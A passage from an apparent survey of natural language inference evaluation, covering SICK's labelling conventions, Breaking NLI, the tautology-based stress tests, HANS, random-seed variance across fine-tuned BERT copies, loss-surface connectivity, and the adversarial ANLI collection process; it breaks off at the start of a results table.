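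Contradiction should also be symmetric, because if two sentences cannot both be true, their order makes no difference. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites Kalouli and colleagues, who found that SICK's annotators sometimes labelled a pair as a contradiction in only one direction. To avoid such inconsistencies in a Japanese version of the corpus, *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) told annotators that both sentences describe the same situation. Even then, all three annotators chose the same label for only 70% of the pairs.

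Some of BERT's apparent errors on SICK follow from the convention it learned. One pair describes a young child running over fallen leaves and a young child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. After training on SNLI, BERT called this pair a contradiction, which is right if both sentences describe the same child, but SICK labels it neutral. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis sampled five of this model's errors, and two were neutral pairs that it called contradictions. The other three were plain mistakes, such as labelling "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral.

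SICK also has ordinary labelling errors. According to *MonaLog* (2019), researchers rechecked 3,016 of its pairs by hand and changed 409 labels, or 14%. They did not choose these pairs at random, so the rate for the whole corpus may differ. But even if 14% of the corpus were mislabelled and BERT had answered all of those pairs correctly, fixing the labels would raise its score only from 57% to about 71%, so labelling errors alone cannot account for the drop.

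Indirect evidence also suggests that the convention matters a great deal. RoBERTa is about 13 points more accurate than ESIM on MNLI but only two points more accurate on SICK, as the next table shows. If SICK were just a harder test of the same skill, a much stronger model should do much better on it. The scores would be expected to barely differ if many of SICK's labels conflict with what the models learned from their training data. SICK is therefore a poor measure of how well models trained on SNLI and MNLI can reason.

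### Average scores on twelve tests

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models on SNLI and MNLI together and tested them on a wide range of inference data. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds because results on some of these tests vary considerably from run to run. The table gives the averages. "Fixed answer" is the score for always giving the most common label. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS and 33% on every other test.

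| Test | Fixed answer | ESIM | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 88.3% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| MNLI matched | 35% | 77.4% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Hard SNLI | at least 33% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Breaking NLI | 87% | 78.5% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| HANS | 50% | 49.9% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Stress test: length mismatch | 35% | 74.2% | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| Stress test: spelling | about 35% | 69.3% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
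| Stress test: antonyms | 100% | 53.2% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Stress test: word overlap | 35% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 33% | 21.0% | 61.3% | 62.1% |
| Stress test: negation | 35% | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| SICK | 57% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 57.3% |

RoBERTa and XLNet pass Breaking NLI and the stress tests for spelling and length mismatch. They do fairly well on hard SNLI and antonyms. They fail the stress tests for word overlap, negation and numerical reasoning. They also fail much of the half of HANS where the answer is not entailment. On SICK they do no better than always giving the same answer, though this may be largely due to the labels.

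Hard SNLI contains the test pairs that a simple model could not label from the hypothesis alone. RoBERTa scores 8.7 points lower on these pairs than on ordinary SNLI pairs, while ESIM scores 13.3 points lower. As with the older models, disputable labels probably account for part of RoBERTa's gap.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, used a different test for reliance on these clues. They fine-tuned the models on complete MNLI pairs, then deleted the premises from the test data. RoBERTa and XLNet both fell to about 35%, the score a model would get by giving every pair the same label. Aspillaga and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to relate the two sentences. But Elazar and colleagues' objection to unnatural inputs applies here too, since a model might give the same label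 to every pair without a premise.

### Breaking NLI: changing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested whether models know how the meanings of common words relate. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set.

| Label | Premise | Change that makes the hypothesis |
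|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The man is holding a saxophone | "a saxophone" becomes "an electric guitar" |
| Entailment | A little girl is very sad | "sad" becomes "unhappy" |
| Neutral | A couple drinking wine | "wine" becomes "champagne" |

The replacements came from lists for learners of English, covering categories such as colours, countries, drinks and synonyms, and from antonyms in WordNet. Every new word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model can't fail merely because a word is unfamiliar. A filter removed odd replacements, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then checked each pair under SNLI's same-event assumption. The label for the first pair in the table also depends on assuming that the premise mentions everything important, because a man could hold both instruments.

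Glockner and colleagues estimate that people label 94.1% of the resulting 8,193 pairs correctly. The models of 2018 did poorly on them. After training on SNLI, ESIM scored 87.9% on SNLI's test set but 65.6% on the new pairs. It correctly labelled 96.1% of the pairs with a changed colour, but only 25.4% of those with a changed country and 3.3% of those with a changed planet.

ESIM's errors depended on which pairs of words it had already seen in contradictions.

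| Training contradictions with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

The pretrained word vectors these models started from made the task harder. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the names of two countries can look almost like synonyms. Another of the models, which kept its word vectors fixed, correctly labelled 46.2% of contradictions when the two words' vectors were moderately similar but only 20.2% when they were nearly identical.

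Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%. None of the systems that Glockner and colleagues tested scored that high, including a simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet (85.8%). Because of this imbalance, they advise against using the test as a main measure of NLI.

RoBERTa and XLNet score ten points higher than always answering "contradiction" would, so a preference for that label cannot explain their results. RoBERTa's 2.5% error rate amounts to about 205 pairs. Even if all of those errors fell on the 1,029 pairs that are not contradictions, it would have labelled 80% of those pairs correctly. Pretraining on large amounts of text probably explains the high scores, since BERT-base scored 95.5% after training on the same labelled pairs as ESIM.

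### The stress tests and their added phrases

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, read 100 pairs that the best sentence encoder from the 2017 MNLI competition had labelled wrongly. They attributed 29% of the errors to the amount of word overlap, 13% to negation words, and smaller shares to antonyms, numbers, long premises and bad grammar. They then wrote programs to generate many pairs for each problem.

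Three of the tests add a phrase to every pair in MNLI's development set.

| Test | Phrase | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | End of the hypothesis |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | End of the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true", five times | End of the premise |

For example, the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent" becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". Both phrases are tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. If *h* is a hypothesis and *T* a tautology, then

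*h* and *T* ≡ *h*,

so a premise entails the longer hypothesis exactly when it entails the original, and contradicts it exactly when it contradicts the original. The same reasoning applies to a phrase added to the premise. Every pair therefore keeps its label.

The name "word overlap" can be confusing. HANS pairs have complete overlap, which can lead a model to answer "entailment". The stress test instead reduces overlap by adding words to the hypothesis that are not in the premise.

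The spelling test adds one small typing error to the hypothesis, such as "teh" for "the", which lowers RoBERTa's and XLNet's scores by only about five points. Adding five tautologies to the premise lowers their scores by about two points, whereas adding one to the hypothesis lowers them by more than 20.

### Whether the added phrases are a fair test

People rarely say "true is true", and the phrase might puzzle a listener, so Naik and colleagues had three annotators label some of the altered pairs. Their labels matched the originals 91% of the time on the word-overlap test and 85% on the length-mismatch test, close to the 89% for individual workers on unaltered MNLI pairs. They did not report a figure for negation. People evidently cope with the added words, so it is reasonable to expect a model to do the same.

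Failure on these tests is harder to interpret. The negation test was supposed to catch models that answer "contradiction" whenever they see a word like "not". But when Naik and colleagues examined the errors of six older models, they found that the models had labelled more pairs neutral and that false contradictions had not become more common. Aspillaga and colleagues found that XLNet and BERT typically mislabelled entailments as neutral, while RoBERTa typically mislabelled neutral pairs as entailments. The word-overlap test, which contains no negation, also lowers RoBERTa's score nearly as much as the negation test does. A low score on the negation test is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on negation words.

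Training on MNLI may explain the "neutral" answers, because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail that the premise does not mention, and "and true is true" also adds something new. But this doesn't explain another result from Aspillaga and colleagues, who added the phrase to the hypothesis between one and five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, and further copies brought it back almost to normal. If the model were only reacting to unmatched words, five copies should have lowered accuracy more than one did.

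Further training on the altered pairs can remove the problem. According to *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap on both the word-overlap and negation tests, without reducing its accuracy on MNLI. This suggests that the gap comes from something missing in MNLI rather than from a limit of the model. However, models may learn only a narrow fix from such training. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple LSTM on MNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached. It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, but only 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red", because it had learned to ignore one phrase rather than to recognise statements that add no information.

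*Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence that the weakness comes from the labelled pairs. The study used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and OCNLI, a Chinese corpus of 50,000 training pairs written much like MNLI's. Each version of the model was tested on the English stress tests.

| XLM-R fine-tuned on | Length mismatch | Word overlap | Negation |
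|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.0% | 65.1% | 61.0% |
| MNLI, machine-translated into Chinese | 85.9% | 71.6% | 63.5% |
| OCNLI | 77.2% | 72.8% | 72.9% |

Length mismatch does little harm, so accuracy on that test roughly indicates each version's ordinary accuracy. With the negation phrase, accuracy is 26 points lower than this after training on MNLI, 22 lower after training on translated MNLI, and only four lower after training on OCNLI. Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for all three versions. The change of language cannot be the main reason either, because the translated pairs leave the model almost as vulnerable to the phrase as the English ones. Something about MNLI's pairs seems to make models sensitive to it, although Hu and colleagues did not find out what.

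The tautology tests are thus a fair check of whether a model can ignore irrelevant words, and RoBERTa and XLNet fail them. But the tests are not a good measure of how well a model understands negation.

### Antonyms and numbers

For the antonym test, a program replaced a noun or adjective in an MNLI sentence with an antonym from WordNet. The original and altered sentences formed a pair labelled "contradiction", such as "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" and "The Joint Venture had justified itself by success". A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. The test is still useful for models given no information about the labels in advance, because the two sentences differ by only one word, which pushes a model towards answering "entailment". The six older models scored between 4% and 36%.

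The automatic labels are sometimes wrong. When three annotators checked 100 pairs, at least two of them chose contradiction for 86, so XLNet's 84.3% is about as high as a score can meaningfully be. RoBERTa scored 79.0%, but only 64% when Aspillaga and colleagues trained it on MNLI alone. Adding SNLI to the training data may have helped, because SNLI's workers often wrote contradictions by swapping a single word.

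The numerical reasoning test starts from sentences in algebra problems. To make an entailment, a program changes a number and adds "more than" or "less than". For instance, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". Reversing the two sentences gives a neutral pair, because someone with less than 750 pounds need not have exactly 350. To make a contradiction, the program either changes the number without adding a phrase or adds a phrase without changing the number. Annotators judged 98% of a sample to be trivial for people.

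ESIM's 21% is below chance because the sentences in every pair are so alike. Naik and colleagues found the same pattern in other older models, which mostly answered "entailment". RoBERTa and XLNet did much better, but they still got nearly four in ten of these easy questions wrong. They did only slightly better on more natural pairs about quantities, drawn from sources such as news and Reddit, where RoBERTa scored 66.1% and XLNet 63.6%.

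RoBERTa and XLNet have nearly the same average, but they make different mistakes. In experiments by Aspillaga and colleagues, XLNet labelled 90% of the entailments correctly and RoBERTa 89% of the neutral pairs, while neither reached 74% on its other two labels. XLNet seems to favour the entailment label and RoBERTa the neutral one.

A high score on this test would not prove that a model can compare numbers. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* gives three rules that ignore the numbers and depend only on whether "more than" or "less than" occurs, and in which sentence. These rules label 82% of the pairs correctly. ESIM learned to do well on the test from 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI then fell substantially, which suggests that it had picked up rules of this kind.

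### Equal averages on HANS with very different errors

Hu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on HANS after training it on MNLI. It labelled 99.7% of the entailed pairs and 55.5% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, for an average of 77.6%. McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers had almost the same average but made mistakes on both kinds of pair about equally often, while nearly all of RoBERTa's errors were non-entailed pairs that it labelled as entailed.

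The 55.5% is an average over three shortcuts. Hu and colleagues report one combined score per shortcut for entailed and non-entailed pairs. Half of the pairs for each shortcut are entailments, so if *s* is the combined score, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs is at least 2*s* − 100%. The true accuracy can be only slightly higher, because RoBERTa made almost no errors on the entailed pairs.

| Shortcut | Combined score | Lowest possible score on non-entailed pairs |
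|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Subsequence | 68.1% | 36.2% |
| Constituent | 69.2% | 38.4% |

RoBERTa has therefore mostly overcome the shortcut that BERT-base could not, and can distinguish who did what to whom when the words appear in a different order. It still labels as entailment most of the non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise, such as the premise "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor slept". Hu and colleagues added more labelled data to the training set, from SNLI and two other corpora, but RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell slightly, to 53.3%.

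Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) found a similar problem with *CONJNLI*, a dataset built from Wikipedia sentences containing "and", "or", "but" or "nor". They removed, added or replaced one of the joined parts to make the second sentence of each pair, and two experts labelled the pairs. A RoBERTa model that scored 87.6% on MNLI scored 65.5% on the 1,000 test pairs, where always answering "neutral" would score 46.7%. It did best on sentences with "but" (81.5%) and worst on those with "or" (59.9%).

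Some of these pairs are inherently difficult. Removing half of an "and" phrase usually leaves something true, but a running time of "9 minutes and 9 seconds" contradicts a running time of 9 minutes. RoBERTa also failed on simple cases. Saha and colleagues took 100 pairs with "and", such as "He received bachelor's degree in 1967 and PhD in 1973" and "He received bachelor's degree in 1967", and changed "and" to "either … or". The new premise means that he received only one of the degrees, so it no longer entails the hypothesis. RoBERTa had labelled most of the original pairs correctly, but it gave all 100 changed pairs the same labels as before.

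## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

A fine-tuned model depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights of the new classifier and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen tested whether runs with different seeds that score the same on MNLI have learned the same thing. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same training pairs three times. They differed only in the classifier's 2,304 initial weights and the order of the pairs.

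### One hundred copies of BERT

On MNLI's matched development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on at most 73%.

The copies also did almost equally well on the half of HANS where the answer is entailment. On the other half, they differed enormously.

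| HANS pairs that are not entailed | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Overlap: "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence: all five kinds | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
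| Constituent: all five kinds | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Every copy scored between 93% and 98% on the entailed overlap pairs, so the better copies did not simply answer "entailment" less often. The best copy's accuracies on entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs add up to at least 148%, and the worst copy's to at most 103%. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would total 100%, so the best copy made real use of sentence structure, while the worst made almost none.

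### The MNLI pairs that every copy got wrong

All 100 copies of the model were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI pairs and wrong on 526, so the seed affected the outcome on only 28% of the pairs. McCoy, Min and Linzen give several examples of pairs that every copy got wrong.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Possible reason for the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "58 percent of Columbia/HCA's beds lie empty" | "58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report." | Entailment | Doubtful label: the premise mentions no report |
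| "One he broke back to about the length of his forearm." | "He snapped it until it was just a couple of inches long." | Contradiction | Requires knowing how long a forearm is |
| "The Kal nodded." | "The Kal then shook its head side to side." | Contradiction | Requires knowing what nodding is |
| "Load time is divided into elemental and coverage related load time." | "Load time is comprised of three parts." | Contradiction | Requires counting |
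| "Clearly, yes." | "Obviously, the answer is yes." | Entailment | Unclear |

Another of these pairs resembles the swaps in HANS. In the premise, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the horses' names. The two sentences share most of their words, but the gold label is contradiction.

### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 copies came from a single pretrained BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that results would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds, fine-tuned each version five times on MNLI, and found that results did vary more.

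| Share of pairs on which two models agree | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning one released model many times therefore understates how much results can vary when the whole training procedure is repeated.

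### Which tests vary most

Zhou and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds. The previous section gives the average scores, and the table below gives the standard deviations across those runs, in percentage points.

| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| SNLI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hard SNLI | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Breaking NLI | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
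| SICK | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Stress test: length mismatch | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Stress test: negation | 0.65 | 2.04 | 3.25 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 0.90 | 1.71 | 2.37 |
| Stress test: antonyms | 0.89 | 1.91 | 2.14 |
| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 5.25 | 3.63 |

Scores vary more on tests with fewer pairs. After correcting for test size, Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's scores still varied 27 times as much on the numerical test as on MNLI. The deviations for HANS look modest because they are for the overall score. In the 100-copy study, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points, but those pairs are a sixth of HANS, so this variation moves the overall score by only about two points.

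Variation this large can reverse a comparison between models. On the numerical test, XLNet's average is 0.9 points higher than RoBERTa's, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single run of RoBERTa would beat a single run of XLNet about 45% of the time. On the word-overlap test, where XLNet leads by 4.4 points, this would happen about 7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. They saved each model every 500 steps, which gave 117 versions per run, and ranked the versions by accuracy on each test. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the versions identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlations among SNLI and the two MNLI sets were above 0.95. These sets correlated much less with the challenge sets, especially the word-overlap and numerical stress tests. Accuracy on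 the numerical test could change greatly from one saved version to the next while MNLI accuracy barely changed.

The correlations above 0.95 arise partly because all three scores rise together during training. The low correlations are more informative, because they mean that a version with a better MNLI score was often no better on the challenge set.

### Splitting the variance of accuracy

Test scores could vary from run to run because each answer changes independently of the others, or because many answers change together. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects as follows.

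Suppose a test has *N* items, and let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets item *i* right and 0 if it does not. The run's accuracy is the average of these values:

Acc = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *C*ᵢ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of its terms, so

Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ).

When *i* and *j* are the same item, the covariance is just the variance of that item. Every other pair of items appears twice, once in each order. Separating the two cases gives

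Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs where *i* < *j*.

The first term measures how unstable individual answers are, and the second measures how far the answers change together.

Take a test of 1,000 items, each of which half of all runs get right. The variance of each item is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the items are independent, every covariance is zero, and

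Var(Acc) = 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025,

so the standard deviation is 0.016, or 1.6 points. Now suppose that any two items have a correlation of 0.1. Their covariance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and there are 499,500 pairs of items, so the second term is

2 × 499,500 × 0.025 / 1,000² = 0.02498.

The total variance is 0.02523, so the standard deviation is 15.9 points. This is ten times the 1.6 points expected if the items were independent, because even a weak correlation adds variance for every pair of items, and there are far more pairs than items. Adding items of the same kind hardly reduces the standard deviation. With 2,000 items, it would fall to 1.1 points if they were independent, but would stay at about 16 with a correlation of 0.1.

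The HANS pairs that swap subject and object are close to this second case. The copies of BERT averaged 19% accuracy on these 1,000 pairs. If the pairs were equally hard and the results on them independent, the standard deviation across copies would be 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation of 17 points would require an average correlation of about 0.19 between results on different pairs.

Zhou and colleagues measured both terms for BERT-base on each test. The table gives the square root of each term, in points, and covariance's share of the total variance.

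| Test | Single items | Covariance | Share from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0.18 | 0.16 | 44% |
| Hard SNLI | 0.30 | 0.27 | 45% |
| Stress test: antonyms | 0.56 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Stress test: word overlap | 0.19 | 0.88 | 96% |
| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 0.33 | 3.74 | 99% |
| HANS | 0.10 | 1.51 | over 99% |

Individual answers are at least as stable on HANS as on MNLI. HANS scores vary more because groups of answers change together, and Zhou and colleagues found that these groups largely match the templates that generated the pairs. A comparison of two sets of pairs about quantities also suggests that templates increase the variation. The standard deviation of RoBERTa-large's score was 4.1 points on a program-generated set but 0.55 on a set from natural sources, although the natural set is only a sixth of the size.

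The covariance term also measures how much the models themselves differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, proved that multiplying it by *N*/(*N* − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. By this estimate, the true accuracy of BERT-base runs has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points on MNLI and 3.7 on the numerical test. The first term mostly reflects chance variation on the particular test items.

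Jordan found the same contrast in image recognition. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the seeds that scored highest on one half did not produce much better models. For networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.03 points on new photographs but 0.26 on sketches. Jordan does not explain why runs differ more on unfamiliar kinds of data.

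### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested one explanation for the differences between runs. Training can be pictured as moving downhill on a surface whose height is the average loss at each setting of the network's weights. If this surface has many low points that fit MNLI equally well, small random differences at the start could decide which one a run reaches.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this surface using the same 100 copies of BERT. They took two copies with weights *θ*_A and *θ*_B and mixed them in different proportions:

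*θ*(*α*) = *αθ*_A + (1 − *α*)*θ*_B.

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from one copy to the other. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss of the mixed models on MNLI pairs at steps of 0.1. The height of the barrier between two copies is the largest amount by which the loss *L* rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends:

barrier = max over *α* of [*L*(*θ*(*α*)) − *αL*(*θ*_A) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*_B)].

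For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.45 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is 0.15. If there is no barrier, the two copies lie in the same basin, a single low region of the surface.

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best on the non-entailed overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected, but barriers separated the two groups. The researchers then sorted all 100 copies into two clusters, based on the largest barrier along any segment of the line between each pair of copies.

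| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those pairs (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

A copy's position on the MNLI loss surface is thus related to its behaviour on HANS, even though the clustering did not use HANS. But by these figures, cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the overlap pairs, and the copies within the larger cluster still differ widely.

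The rule each cluster has learned is less clear. The larger cluster tends to do worse on non-entailed constituent pairs, and Juneja and colleagues infer that its copies recognise grammatical units but wrongly label them as entailed by the premise. They describe the smaller cluster as treating sentences as unordered collections of words. That cannot fully explain its behaviour, because a model that relied only on shared words would also fail on the constituent pairs.

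The regions are also less separate than the barriers suggest, because Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stays almost constant. Training the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the clustering but only slightly changed the spread of scores on the overlap pairs. RoBERTa did better on those pairs and showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its runs were about as high as BERT's. Separate basins may therefore explain some of BERT's variation, but they do not explain why fine-tuned models vary in general. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) applied the straight-line test to another question in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*. They found that straight paths mostly connect language models fine-tuned for NLI in English and in other languages, but rarely connect those fine-tuned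 for mathematics.

Different ways of generalising can exist even within a single fine-tuned model. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, repeatedly disabled half of one BERT model, choosing a different half each time. The reduced models all stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS pair, with an "if" clause in the premise, ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They all shared nine attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer), four of which mainly linked words that occur in both sentences. Removing the shared heads sharply lowered accuracy on HANS instead of stopping the model from using the shortcut, apparently because the parts of the network that handle grammar build on their output.

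### What a single run can show

One run measures MNLI accuracy well. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.24 points, so a BERT-base score will usually be within half a point of the average. One run can also show that a training procedure can produce a particular failure or success, but not how typical that result is. In the original HANS study, BERT scored 0% both on swapped subjects and objects and on passives. None of the 100 copies scored above 4% on passives, so that failure is a stable result of fine-tuning this BERT on MNLI. Scores on swaps varied with the seed, averaging 19% and reaching 66% in one copy.

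Averaging over runs reduces the error slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of 17 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 5.4 points. Many researchers do not average over runs at all. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) cite a 2022 analysis of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. In the ten-seed study, Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance along with the mean, so that readers can tell unstable individual answers from groups of answers that change together.

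Researchers usually choose between runs, or saved versions of one run, by development-set score. With MNLI, this mostly selects for something other than generalisation. More than half of the variance in BERT-base's MNLI score comes from the single-item term (the variance of individual items), so much of the top-scoring run's lead is luck. The MNLI set also contains too few exceptions to the overlap shortcut to have much effect on which run scores highest.

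MNLI accuracy gives some information about how a copy generalises. Juneja and colleagues found that, among the 100 copies, those with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do better on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and choosing the highest scorers would tend to avoid the weaker cluster. But the same copies tended to do worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs, so choosing them would favour one kind of generalisation over another.

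Zhou and colleagues used accuracy on 80% of each challenge set to choose a saved version of BERT-base, then tested that version on the other 20%.

| Test | Accuracy when chosen by MNLI | Accuracy when chosen by the challenge set | Standard deviation, chosen by MNLI (points) | Standard deviation, chosen by the challenge set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% | 0.88 | 2.70 |
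| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 41.1% | 48.2% | 3.49 | 2.64 |

Better versions therefore existed within the same runs, but choosing by MNLI performance missed them. Choosing with labelled examples of exactly the kind being tested improved results by at most about seven points, and large differences between seeds remained. This method also requires knowing the weakness in advance, and it may favour a version that handles one set of templates without being better at inference in general.

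## ANLI, a test written by people to fool the model

HANS and the stress tests check for weaknesses that researchers already suspected. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid people to look for new ones by writing hypotheses until a trained model gave a wrong answer. They built the corpus, ANLI, in three rounds, using a stronger model in each new round.

### One round, step by step

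The writers were workers on Mechanical Turk, and the model they tried to fool is called the opponent here.

1. The writer receives a premise of several sentences, which Nie and colleagues call the context, and a target label.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that deserves the target label but that the opponent might get wrong.
3. The opponent labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label. If it was right, the writer tries again with the same context and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
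4. If the opponent was wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed.
5. Two other workers label the pair. If both choose the writer's label, the pair counts as a verified error. If only one does, a third worker decides.
6. The researchers train a new model on the enlarged training data, and it becomes the opponent in the next round.

In one pair from round 2, the context is a Wikipedia passage explaining that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The writer was asked for a contradiction and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The opponent, a RoBERTa model, predicted entailment, perhaps partly because most of the hypothesis's words also occur in the passage. The first verifier chose contradiction and the second chose neutral. A third chose contradiction, so the pair went into the development set.

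The development and test sets contain only verified model errors. The training set also includes the hypotheses that failed to fool the model, and nobody checked their labels. Based on the published error rates, only about 6% of the 162,865 training pairs are verified errors.

### Three rounds and their opponents

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large |
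| Opponent's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE |
| Average tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Opponent disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

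Nie and colleagues converted FEVER, a fact-checking corpus of claims and evidence from Wikipedia, to NLI pairs. In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The program picked one model at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single training run.

The verified error rate fell by more than half after round 1. It rose slightly in round 3, but only because the contexts became more varied. On Wikipedia contexts alone, it fell again, to 6.9%. The model's pretraining and labelled data both changed between rounds 1 and 2, so it is unclear from these rates how much each contributed to the drop.

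The verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and only 49% in each later round. As the models improved, a larger share of their disagreements with writers came from a writer's mistake or a doubtful label. Without the verification step, about half of the test pairs in rounds 2 and 3 would have had labels that other people did not support.

### Scores on the three rounds

The labels in each test set are balanced, so chance is 33%. The MNLI scores are for the matched development set.

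| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
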